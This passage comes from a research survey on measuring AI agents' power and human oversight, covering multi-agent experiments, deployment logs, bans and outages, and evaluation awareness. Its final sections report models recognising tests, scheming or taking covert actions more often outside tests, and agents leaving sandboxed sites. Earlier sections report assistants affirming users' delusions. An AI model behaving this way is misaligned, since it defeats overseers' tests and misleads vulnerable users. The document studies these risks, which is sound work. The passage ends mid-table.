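*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a simpler test. A model answers a question alone, then answers again after reading that several other models unanimously chose a different answer. When models gave up a correct answer, they mostly switched to the group's answer rather than to one of the other options, which suggests that they were following the group and not just becoming less sure. The test also measures how often a model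 that answered incorrectly accepts a correct answer from the group. A low conformity rate isn't necessarily good, since a model that ignores everyone will also ignore corrections.

Language models may follow their peers more closely than people do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) analysed group discussions and found that models' revised choices matched those of their peers more than humans' did. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a statistical model of what the groups did, and agents can converge by noticing the same fact as well as by copying one another.

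Messages can also affect what agents do in games with conflicting interests. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent sent the other a non-binding one-sentence message before each round. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Agents that exchanged messages also earned more on average.

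Most of the difference came from Qwen and Granite, which switched back and forth in nearly every round when they could not communicate. The switching rate fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

This reduction of 44.9 points measures the effect of having a channel for messages. Both agents wrote messages, so if writing down a plan makes an agent more likely to stick to it, the figure overstates one agent's influence on the other. Lorè and colleagues therefore replayed some decisions after attributing an agent's own words to its partner, swapping in unrelated text, or removing the message. A researcher needs all of these comparisons to separate the influence of a partner's words from the effect of reading or writing any words.

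### Power over another agent's reward

An agent can harm another without changing how it behaves, for instance by spoiling its work. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure power by its effect on reward:

power of j over i = i's expected reward if everyone acts as usual − i's expected reward if j takes the worst action for i, for one step

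After that step, everyone returns to their usual behaviour. The formula measures j's power over i even if j never takes the harmful action. It is also relative to j's alternatives. If i loses ten points whatever j does, j has no power over i by this measure, because j cannot make the loss any larger.

In one of Li and Dennis's games, two agents that both choose X get 3 points each. Either could instead choose Z, which would leave the other with nothing, so an agent that chooses X gives the other a power of 3 over it. Choosing Y guarantees 2 points and gives the other no power. Each agent maximises its reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. X is then worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so an agent should accept Y's lower reward when λ exceeds one third.

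They tested this in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each agent has a distant private pot, and they share a closer one. The pair can make nine soups if one agent uses the shared pot, or eight if both use their private pots. But the other agent can ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding one wrong ingredient, which neither agent can remove.

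Li and Dennis then changed the game so that mixing ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. The table compares agents trained only on the task with agents that were also penalized at every step for the power others had over them. The power figures are sums of the possible loss at each step of an episode, so they can exceed the total reward.

| Game and training | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
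|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for power (λ = 0.25) | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, with a penalty for power (λ = 0.0001) | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the ordinary game, the agents gave up 10 per cent of their reward to reduce the power others had over each of them by about 60 per cent. In the explosive version, the task reward did not reflect the danger. Agents that could be ruined by one wrong move scored higher than the safer ones because nobody made that move.

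A second training method, which occasionally forced one agent to sabotage the other, did nearly as well in the ordinary game. In the explosive game, it left the average power over the first agent at about 297,000. With λ at 0.0001, sabotage happened so rarely during training that the agents had little chance to learn from it. Agents may similarly learn little from ordinary experience about rare but catastrophic uses of power.

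### When one player's power costs another's

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos worked with Alex Turner to extend POWER to games with multiple players. POWER is the best result an agent could achieve, averaged over the goals it might have. In a game, that result depends on the other players, so Stavrianos holds their strategies fixed and measures how well a player could do, averaged over goals, by responding perfectly.

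He proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, the players' POWER adds up to at least that number. The two sums are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

A coin game shows why the total can be higher. Two agents each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the choices are the same and loses a point to it if they differ, so the two rewards always add up to zero.

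| Matcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays heads | Matcher's POWER | Mismatcher's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% of the time | 50% of the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, either agent could win every round against the other's current strategy, although they couldn't both do so at once. As each agent plays better, it leaves the other fewer mistakes to exploit. An agent's POWER depends only on how the others play, so playing better doesn't raise its own.

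Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as competing agents become more capable. One reader replied that the theorem is obvious, because better play by one side in a game of complete conflict leaves less for the other. Turner answered that he had at first expected total power to stay constant whatever the players did. The larger limitation is that the theorem assumes complete conflict. It doesn't show how power trades off between agents whose interests partly overlap, such as a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent that both gain from a completed sale. Stavrianos leaves these cases to later work.

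This definition can also measure power-over. The mismatcher lowers the matcher's POWER from 1 to 0 by switching from always playing heads to tossing a coin. We make the same comparison when we calculate a worker's options under each policy that a scheduling program could adopt.

### Estimating empowerment from an agent's text

Calculating power exactly is feasible in a coin game but not on the web, where an agent sees long pages of text and can type almost anything. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents an estimator for this setting. The method collects records of an agent's observations and actions and converts the text to lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists.

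Neural networks then learn to pick out what the agent saw later from decoys taken from other runs. They score the candidates in two ways, once using the agent's current observation and action, and once using the observation alone. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

This is the agent's *effective* empowerment, which is based on the actions it takes and so leaves out options it never uses. Song and colleagues could also calculate empowerment directly on a small grid and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In these settings, the estimates and the direct calculations ranked situations similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

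Agents' estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle when they had no instructions to reason step by step. In the puzzle, it rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits when agents remembered three previous steps instead of none. More capable models usually had higher empowerment, while adding boxes or disks brought agents further below the theoretical maximum.

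Song and colleagues also tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Empowerment correlated strongly with task reward on three of the four kinds of site (0.83 to 0.94), but not on the shopping site. Song and colleagues suggest that success there depended more on reasoning about prices than on being able to reach the right pages. The correlation across all the sites together was much lower, at 0.39.

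Some high scores reflected little useful control. On tasks involving a copy of Reddit, one model left the copy for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs, which raised its score even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, the smaller models invented invalid commands. These produced many different error messages, which the estimator counted as different outcomes.

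The estimator may be more useful for finding important moments than for ranking agents. Song and colleagues hid the login details for a shop's administration site on another page. GPT-4o with memory found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment was 0.154 bits when it typed a valid password and −0.112 bits when it typed an invalid one. The negative value is an approximation error, since true empowerment cannot be below zero. An operator could use such jumps to detect when an agent has gained access to something, without having to list every dangerous action beforehand. But the estimate concerns power-to, and Song and colleagues say it doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions.

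### Power within a workflow

When several agents share a job, the order of the work can give one of them power over the rest. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues represent a job as a Petri net, a diagram in which each step uses up the results of earlier steps and produces new ones. They compare four measures of each agent's relative power. *Usability* is the agent's average share of the steps, with each step divided among all the agents able to do it. The *gatekeeper* index counts the steps that depend directly on steps the agent can do. The other two are the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices, which here count a coalition of agents as "winning" if its members can finish the job.

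In one example, all three agents can do the first two steps, but only the first agent can do the last.

| Measure | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gatekeeper | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The voting indices assign all the power to the first agent because the others can't finish without it. The gatekeeper index assigns no power to this bottleneck because no step follows the last one. In a model of table football, the gatekeeper index also assigns no power to the attackers, although only they can score. The voting indices generally rank the attackers above the defenders.

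The right measure depends on what the agents might do. If the first agent could refuse to act, the voting indices describe its power to block the job. But Marino and colleagues assume that agents act whenever they can, so no agent would use that power. The voting indices are also slow to calculate because each extra agent doubles the number of coalitions, and 20 agents form about a million. All four measures describe the design of a process, so they can be useful before anyone builds it, but they don't show how real agents would behave in it.

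### From small environments to deployed agents

The effect sizes in these experiments are unlikely to carry over to other agents. Messages reduced switching ten times as much in Qwen as in Falcon, although the two models are similar in size and played the same games. The debates and repeated games used small models, and the debates used identical copies of one model. Deployed agents may be much larger, come from rival firms and have instructions to distrust one another. The experiments don't show whether these differences would make agents easier or harder to influence.

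The warnings carry over better to deployed systems, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that an inference is unsafe. Lowe and colleagues used tiny agents, but they showed that messages can be informative without influencing the agents that receive them. Batra and colleagues showed that agreement among agents can grow while their independence shrinks. Anyone who draws conclusions from informative messages or agreement in a deployed system needs a reason to think that the same thing isn't happening there.

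Li and Dennis's measure loses the most reliability outside a simulator. Their agents had six possible actions, and the experimenters could try the worst one and then reset the simulated kitchen. An agent with a business email account can write almost anything, and testers can't undo the effects of a cancelled order on a supplier. They would have to search for harmful actions in a simulated copy of the business, and would probably miss some. A low result would then mean only that the testers had not found a way for one agent to do much damage. The measure could also miss harm that takes several steps, which Li and Dennis leave to future work.

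Rerunning a single decision is easier. Suppose a company has kept everything its purchasing agent read before cancelling an order. It can give the same model that text many times, both with the original message from the supplier's agent and with a neutral message in its place. If the agent cancels in 80 per cent of runs with the original message and 30 per cent with the neutral one, the original message had an M of 0.50 over that decision.

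This works only for the next action, because the supplier's agent would have replied differently to a different decision, and the company has no record of those replies. To measure the effect on the whole negotiation, the company could randomly withhold or delay some messages between its own agents while they work. It would have to randomise entire teams of agents because, like people in the same workplace, agents pass information to one another.

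## What records of deployed systems show

Companies that run AI systems keep records of what people ask and what the systems do in reply. These records cover decisions about marriages, illnesses and company software, where more is at stake than a signature or part of a £1 bonus. They usually don't show what people would have done without the AI system, so they can show where it might be changing what people do, but not by how much. Bans and outages occasionally provide a comparison group.

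### Disempowerment potential in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1,499,397 conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service of the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

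In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her to put economic needs first, although she cares more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment in her name that misstates her position. This sense of disempowerment differs from the bystander's loss of options in the grid worlds, because even a prisoner with very few options can be empowered under this definition if she understands her situation and acts on her own values.

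A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this with the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her illness. That control creates potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient loses anything depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her own best interest.

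| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms doubtful beliefs or supplies false information | It agrees that the government is plotting against the user |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the assistant | She trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or acts that involve her values | She does this in many areas of her life |

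For the same reason, Sharma and colleagues hold that deference disempowers someone only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that conflict with her values. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them, without necessarily being disempowered. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference creates potential for harm, especially without informed consent. In Oberman's model, by contrast, a person who defers more can guarantee herself less, even if her adviser never takes advantage of her deference.

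They also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it for daily functioning, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. Conversations with stronger signs of these factors generally had more disempowerment potential. However, the same AI model rated both from the same transcript, so part of the correlation may come from how that model interprets emotional conversations.

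### How the classifier worked and what it found

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers worked with statistics and summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales, one for each kind of potential and each amplifying factor.

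To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating in 74 per cent of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96 per cent. That is good enough to find broad patterns, but less reassuring for severe cases, the rarest category. If there were ten moderate cases for every severe one, rating a tenth of the moderate cases as severe could double the apparent number of severe cases. The first filter caused a smaller undercount. In a separate test, it discarded about 12 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

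| Sign in the conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe value judgment or action distortion potential | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Evidence that a user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Evidence that a user took an action at odds with her values | 0.018% |

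The rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who asks for advice about her marriage.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The estimate assumes the same rate as on Claude.ai, although they expect rates to differ between providers.

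In conversations with reality distortion potential, the assistant enthusiastically agreed with what the user already suspected more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. The user then built on its agreement. For example, some users described ordinary coincidences as evidence of organised stalking, and the assistant replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". With action distortion, the most common pattern was complete scripting. Some users asked the assistant to write every message to a romantic partner, and it supplied the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending each one.

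We cannot determine M from either pattern, because users often supplied the beliefs themselves and we cannot tell from the transcripts which suspicions would have faded without the assistant's encouragement.

### Evidence of actual harm

The two smallest percentages in the table correspond to roughly 720 and 270 conversations. In the first group, users adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the assistant had endorsed, and some acted on them by ending relationships, filing documents or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In the second group, users regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, often to partners or relatives, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me".

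Regret is unusually useful evidence because it includes the user's own estimate of the baseline. A user who tells the assistant that she should have followed her intuition is saying that she would have acted differently without the assistant. She may misremember, or blame the assistant for something she would have done anyway, but most logs contain no estimate of the baseline.

Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, because many people who regret taking advice never go back to tell the assistant. They found no harmful distortion of value judgments in this sample, but people may not notice such a change for years. The rates could instead be too high if the classifier raised false alarms. The researchers tested this part of the classifier on only a handful of genuine cases, but argue that if it were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many obvious ones while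 searching for those cases.

### User approval and the rise during 2025

Claude.ai users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For all three kinds of potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret.

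These ratings suggest that training a model directly on user approval could encourage disempowering replies. They do not show that users prefer such replies to better ones, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated an alternative. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training assistants to predict which replies people will like. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had the preference model choose among 32 replies to each. Its choices barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so it was a safer training signal than raw user approval but did not discourage such replies.

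The researchers also examined over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly from about June, but stayed below 10 per cent. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a change caused only by the new models should have been more abrupt.

Several other explanations are possible. People talked more about high-risk topics such as relationships, but rates also rose within those topics, so this cannot be the whole reason. Users may have become more willing to reveal personal problems. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 ratings concern conversations with disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about failed answers. If a better model eliminates 250 of the complaints, the share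 with disempowerment potential rises from 5 to 6.7 per cent, even with the same number of such conversations. The data are not enough to separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that assistants became more disempowering, though it is a good reason to keep measuring.

### What agents do and how people supervise them

An agent's permissions are part of the base of its power, and outsiders can get some idea of which permissions are available from public collections of software tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. "Action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over the period.

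Most of these action tools support medium-stakes tasks, though some can carry out financial transactions. Software development accounted for 67 per cent of all the tools and 90 per cent of downloads, so agents have gained more ways to act, mostly on code. A public collection of tools cannot show which permissions a particular company has granted its agent, or whether anyone behaved differently as a result.

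Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring what agents do. It combines records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with 998,481 tool calls by agents that other businesses built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of outside software, such as running a program. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.

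| Record | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | The median is about 45 seconds. The cut-off for the longest 0.1 per cent rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 | Harder tasks lengthen turns and faster models shorten them |
| Automatic approval of every action | About 20 per cent of new users' sessions, over 40 per cent by a user's 750th session | The default requires manual approval, so some users may only be changing a setting |
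| Interruptions by the user | 5 per cent of turns for new users, about 9 per cent for experienced ones | Experienced users may attempt harder work |
| Human involvement | 73 per cent of tool calls | Claude made the classification and sometimes saw a human where there was none |
| Irreversible actions | 0.8 per cent of tool calls | One agent that edits files thousands of times lowers the average |

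More experienced users rely more on automatic approval and also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic suggests that they stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The stated reasons for interrupting are partly consistent with this. In about a third of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But a user who notices one mistake may miss others, so the interruption rate does not measure how well people supervise.

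People were also involved in a smaller share of tool calls on complex tasks (67 per cent), where the agent had more decisions to make, than on the simplest ones (87 per cent). Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

When Claude Code stopped without being interrupted, the most common reason, accounting for 35 per cent of these stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user makes the decision, but because the agent chooses which approaches to list, it has an opportunity for agenda control. A record of the user's choices would not show whether the agent had left out a good approach.

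Approvals are equally hard to interpret. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its official policy allows. It recommends recording how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and what information they can see. It also recommends inserting proposals that contain a serious error and are blocked from taking effect. For example, if reviewers reject 60 per cent of faulty payments and 2 per cent of sound ones, an error raises the probability of rejection by 58 percentage points. If they reject 2 per cent of both, their approval provides very little evidence that a payment is sound, even though the log shows a human decision for every payment.

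People outside these companies see less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates 30 agents on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Six of them, all on business platforms, could run at levels 3 to 5 in response to an event such as a new email, without human involvement during the task. In a separate count, six of the 30 agents showed summaries of their reasoning but no detailed record of the tools they had used.

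### Why delegation is not yet power

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

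METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found problems with another of Anthropic's internal measures, a survey of how people used its model. The company's February 2026 risk report relied partly on this survey. METR concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample, the framing and detail of the questions, and the difficulty of giving well-calibrated answers. This criticism does not show that the later figures are wrong, but it is a reason to have them checked independently.

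Even an accurate figure would only measure how much work people delegate, and they can delegate a lot without changing what their organisation does. For example, AI might write 80 per cent of the code at two companies. At the first, engineers specify each function and the AI system writes roughly what they would have written, but faster. At the second, the system decides which features to build and engineers approve its work without reading it. The system has much more influence over the second company's products, even though the share of code is the same.

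The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's output. This suggests that people still have a chance to reject the code. It doesn't show how often they do, or whether they would catch a bad design.

Delegation can turn into power if the work becomes hard to take back. Harsanyi measured the strength of power by what the respondent loses by refusing, and a company that could no longer maintain its software without an AI system would lose a great deal. The company can measure at least part of that loss by removing the system for a while, but not by counting the share of code the system writes.

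### A 19-day ban

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw the model from all customers. Access returned on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this suspension as a natural experiment, an event outside users' control that changes what some people can access.

Hua studied 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and 8,908 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and never used Fable 5. Hua measured the share of each group's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged within seven days, and compared how that share changed in the two groups over the days when Fable 5 became unavailable and then returned. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all developers equally, such as a public holiday.

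| Period | Share of the 297 developers' pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First three days of access | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| Two weeks after access returned | 26.9% |

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. In Dahl's terms, access had an M of 0.014 over merging, though the true value may be zero. The developers also didn't slow down during the suspension, when they opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 after the suspension. So losing Fable 5 hardly changed how much people finished, even though they had handed most of this work to it.

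During the suspension, three quarters of these pull requests named Opus 4.8, so Hua compared one AI model with another. As with the two insurance advisers, a small difference between the models does not mean that either has little effect. Hua found a similar result when developers switched models voluntarily. Across five upgrades involving 1,208 developers, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

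The merge rate also had little room to rise, because developers who later used Fable 5 were getting 92.7 per cent of their pull requests merged before its release. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95 per cent themselves, and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows mainly that the author accepted the code. The merge rate would not show whether Fable 5 led people to build different features or choose a different design.

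The suspension is better evidence of the government's power. If developers would have kept using Fable 5 as much as in its first three days, the directive had an M of about −0.81 over its use. But some of that early use was probably out of curiosity, and if use would have fallen anyway to its later level of 26.9 per cent, M was about −0.26. That low level also suggests that many of these developers could manage without the model, and so that it had little power over them.

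### Outages, an earlier ban and staged access

Outages can provide a baseline closer to having no AI at all. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) assembled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade to profit from price differences and similar opportunities. The programs' owners regularly release new versions. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was still low two days later and rebounded on the third day.

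Programs already in operation kept trading as usual. The outages therefore appear to have affected people writing software, but not trades by finished software. Wu had no record of which owners used which AI provider or switched to another during an outage, so the estimate averages over people who lost their assistant and people who did not. The rebound also suggests that outages delayed releases more than they prevented them.

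Other disruptions had mixed effects. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in 2025 that share trading fell markedly during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with recent news. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied software developers in Italy during the country's temporary ChatGPT ban in 2023. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of work, though less experienced developers improved on both. *AI and jobs* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT may have been hindering those developers, but notes that such explanations are hard to test because natural experiments often lack detailed data on individual tasks.

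A short interruption can also miss effects that build up over time. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. Like the shoppers who had come to prefer the premium brand, these workers had already changed, so a day without the assistant could not return them to their original pace.

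Companies can create better comparisons by controlling who gets access and when. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied Microsoft's release of two programming agents. It compared engineers who used the tools in one week of January 2026 with a forecast built from colleagues who never used them. But those engineers had chosen to start using the tools, and early adopters may have been about to become more productive anyway.

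Random assignment removes this problem. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which access to an AI assistant cut the time customer-service workers took to identify a customer's problem by 8.2 per cent, or 3.2 seconds. It also lowered the share of dissatisfied customers by 1.2 percentage points, from about 35 per cent. So the assistant had a small measurable effect on people who never used it themselves. The share of customers who came back within three days hardly changed, which suggests that the assistant made the service quicker and more pleasant without solving more problems.

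### Who can observe each dimension

Evidence about the different dimensions of power is in different places. In the table, the developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the business that deploys it. Anthropic is both for Claude Code. When customers build their own agents, Anthropic sees separate requests that it cannot reliably link into a session, and it cannot tell whether a person reviews the result later. An outsider is anyone with only public information, such as an academic or a regulator who has no legal right to the logs.

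| Dimension | Observable in deployment? | By whom | From which record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Mostly | The operator. Outsiders see only which tools are publicly available | Permission settings, budgets, public tool collections |
| Means | Yes | The operator, and the developer for requests to its model. Users see messages but not always tool calls | Conversation and tool-call logs |
| Scope | Partly | Users for their own behaviour, and the operator where it can follow what they do next | Logs linked to later purchases, payments or merged code |
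| Domain | Yes for users, seldom for other people | The operator and the developer | Account records, which omit bystanders |
| Amount (M) | Only with a baseline | The operator or developer by randomising access, and outsiders during some bans and outages | Outcomes for people with and without access |
| Cost | Partly | The operator for its own spending, and users for what refusing would cost them | Bills, surveys, behaviour after people lose access |
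| Agenda control | Partly | The operator or developer, if it keeps the options that the system discarded. Users usually see only the final list | Full lists of candidates, reruns with a different ranking rule |
| Shaped wants | Rarely | Users in part, and an operator or developer that plans a long study before people start | Preferences before first use, and a comparison group that starts much later |

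## Instruction-following and incidents as evidence of human power over AI

Dahl's M can also measure people's power over an AI system, with the operator as the actor and the system as the respondent. The operator's M is

M = P(act | instruction) − P(act | no instruction)

Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent two instructions, and withholds each one on a random sample of orders to find the baseline.

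| Instruction | Agent does it when instructed | Agent does it anyway | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write politely to suppliers | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Ask a manager before spending over $500 | 80% | 15% | 0.65 |

As with the two navigation apps, the higher compliance rate goes with the smaller M. An operator who gave only instructions like the politeness one would resemble Dahl's chameleon.

A small M doesn't show that the agent would disobey, either. With a baseline of 98 per cent, M cannot exceed 0.02 however obedient the agent is. To learn more, the company would have to ask for something the agent seldom does unprompted, or forbid the quickest way of finishing a task. (For a prohibition, the act to count is holding back.)

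The agent may be polite because its developer trained it to be. Comparing the model before and after that training could yield a large M for the developer over the same behaviour, even though the operator's M is 0.01.

### When a system recognises a test

Companies usually check whether a system follows instructions before they release it. The results may not carry over to ordinary use if the system can recognise a test and behaves differently in one. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of the change in behaviour:

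evaluation differential = P(act | test-like context) − P(act | context like ordinary use)

M varies the instruction and keeps the context fixed, whereas the evaluation differential varies the context. A company needs to measure all four combinations of instruction and context to see how the two interact. The bottom row here repeats the spending instruction from the first table, and the top row is a hypothetical measurement of the same instruction in an obvious test.

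| Agent asks before spending over $500 | With the instruction | Without it | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 98% | 90% | 0.08 |
| Ordinary use | 80% | 15% | 0.65 |

The test overstates compliance by 18 percentage points. It also understates the operator's M, because an agent that recognises the test asks for approval even without the instruction. A company that relied on the test might drop the instruction as redundant, and the agent would then ask for approval only 15 per cent of the time.

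More testing of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot identify the differential, which is the difference between how often a model performs an act in tests and in ordinary use. For example, one model might perform an act in every test and never in ordinary use, while another performs it half the time in both. If half of the runs came from each context, both models would score 50 per cent.

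A difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use can invalidate some safety claims but not others. In an example by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10 per cent. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, the rate in use is 25 per cent and the claim is false. A claim that the model *can* scheme would still be true, because it schemed at least once in the tests.

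### How well models recognise tests, and whether it matters

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

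A model that can tell whether a transcript comes from a test when someone asks may not consider the question while working. The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Models of every family rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those with other models, so their ratings partly reflected writing style.

Small models are worse at telling tests from real use, and some recognise little more than the format of a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 models that anyone can download. The best scored 0.714, compared with an earlier human score of 0.819. In a second set of prompts, some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and one version of Llama fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

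Developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model made such remarks at similar rates in safety tests and in real traffic, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evidence from inside the models supports that warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activations. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26 per cent of problems in a standard programming test, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

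The evidence above does not show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, which requires an experiment. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran one. The model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. They had also trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert actions but made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

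Nayan and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they told models what kind of situation the models were in. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that 35 models complied with.

| What the prompt added | Share of harmful requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
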